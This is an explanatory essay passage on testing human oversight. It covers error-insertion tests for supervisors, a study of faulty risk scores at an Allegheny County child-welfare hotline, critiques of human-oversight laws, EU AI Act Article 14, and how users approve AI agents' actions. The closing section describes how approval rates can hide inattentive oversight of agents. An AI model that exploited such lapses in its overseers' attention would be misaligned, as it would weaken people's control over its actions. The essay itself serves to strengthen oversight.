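As with raters, the direct way to test a supervisor is to insert outputs known to be wrong. If she catches 62 of 100 inserted errors, her detection rate is 62%, plus or minus about 10 points. With 20 inserted errors, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to be much use for judging one person. Even with 100, a fall from 62% to 50% between two tests could be due to chance, so it makes sense to pool a team's results before drawing conclusions. The test should also count how often she rejects correct outputs, since rejecting everything would give her a perfect detection rate.

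The detection rate also gives an estimate of the errors that remain:

$$\text{real errors} \approx \frac{\text{real errors caught}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

If she caught 62 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 100, so about 38 got through. Allowing for the 10-point margin, that number could be from about 24 to 57.

Here too, the inserted errors have to be as hard to notice as the current model's real ones. The mistakes supervisors caught are too easy on average, so the inserted errors should include mistakes found by checking a random sample of approved outputs. Some should be false alarms and others omissions, such as a breathing pause the software failed to mark, because a person may be good at questioning what the model reports but poor at noticing what it leaves out.

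Inserting errors too often changes the behaviour being tested. Suppose a supervisor reviews 500 outputs a day and normally meets five errors. Inserting five more a day would complete a 100-error test in 20 working days, but it would double the error rate, and she might start looking harder. Inserting one a day would disturb her less but take 100 working days. Supervisors should know that tests happen but not which outputs are tests, and the software must stop an inserted error from taking effect if somebody approves it. Telling supervisors afterwards which errors they missed lets the test also serve as practice.

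### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Inserting errors would be unethical in some live work, such as deciding whether to investigate suspected child abuse. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, errors were introduced into this work by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. For the highest-risk cases, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

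The county later discovered that a fault had entered some records as zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. Most were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done.

The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have placed in the highest-risk category, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed and around 30% of the rest. The families' later treatment supports these choices. After investigating families in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low and 15% of the others.

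In these data, workers were better at catching cases the software had scored too low than at dismissing those it had scored too high. They investigated 66% of all cases shown as highest-risk, and 57% of those wrongly placed in that category. For lower scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions.

Workers may have made these decisions without noticing a fault. A worker who weighed both the score and the call would also investigate more of the underrated cases, because those calls would sound worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call, look up the original records and draw on experience from before the tool existed. New staff might not do as well, since they would never have learned to read the records without a score. The researchers also treat the recalculated score as correct, but it is only what the tool should have displayed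 and can still be wrong about a child.

### When oversight legitimises a flawed tool

Laws often rely on people being able to do what these call workers did. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if people review the important decisions.

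Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably perform this kind of oversight, and that requiring it anyway does harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who failed to overrule the tool. This goes further than the humanwashing objection, which is about vague descriptions, because Green argues that even a precise rule about who may overrule the algorithm can give false security.

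Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, add that an attentive overseer may still defeat the system's purpose. Suppose an employment service wants to direct training places to people with care duties, who have more trouble finding work. Caseworkers who prefer candidates likely to get a job quickly could undo this by overruling the software in only a few cases. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good, and somebody has to check whether the overrides serve the policy's goals.

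The hotline is a useful test of Green's argument because the survey included the manuals for the same tool. The results are evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. But they come from trained workers who had their own sources of information, and nobody knew how those workers would respond to faulty scores until a fault occurred. The results don't support a rule that assumes every official who can override an algorithm will do as well.

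Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and could adopt it only after public review and approval. This is a better rule than requiring a human in every case without checking whether the oversight works. An inserted-error test on old cases would supply much of the evidence, and its expense would be small compared with the harm to real families if failures were discovered only in live cases.

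### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
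- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

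These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply in 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the whole act is expected to be in force that year.

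Article 14 does more than require a human in the loop, because it lists what that person must be able to do. But it sets no minimum rate at which the overseer must catch errors. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer might still miss most of the errors. Organisations that want to know whether their oversight works will have to measure it themselves, and the delay gives them time to record how well staff work before a new system arrives.

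### Approving an AI agent's actions

The problem arises more often with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before some steps, and a busy user may answer dozens of requests in an hour.

The share that users approve is easy to record and easy to misread. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful:

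| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 50 | 2 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 0 | 48 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

A user who approves 95% of an agent's actions may be supervising it perfectly or hardly at all. If the rate rises over several months, the agent may have improved or the user may have stopped reading the requests. Low rates are also hard to interpret. The support agents used 38% of their assistant's suggestions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study in which programmers accepted 27% to 46% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. These figures are a poor guide to how people treat permission requests, because ignoring a suggested reply doesn't interrupt the work, while rejecting an agent's action may halt the whole task.

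Approval time is also some evidence of whether a user read what she approved. If she approves a twenty-line command in one second, she has not read it. A longer delay is weak evidence that she did, because she may have been doing something else.

The approval rate does show how much of the user's effort goes into saying yes. If she approves 950 of 1,000 requests, she gets far more practice at approving than at refusing. If the agent asked only about actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as deleting data or paying an invoice, she would have more time for each request. The agent can do the rest inside a restricted copy of the system, where mistakes can be undone.

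The inserted-error test also works here. The software can occasionally propose an action that is clearly outside the task, such as deleting a folder the user never mentioned, and block it even if the user approves. If users approve 40 of 100 such proposals, their permission is a weak safeguard against that kind of mistake, even if their other approvals look sensible.
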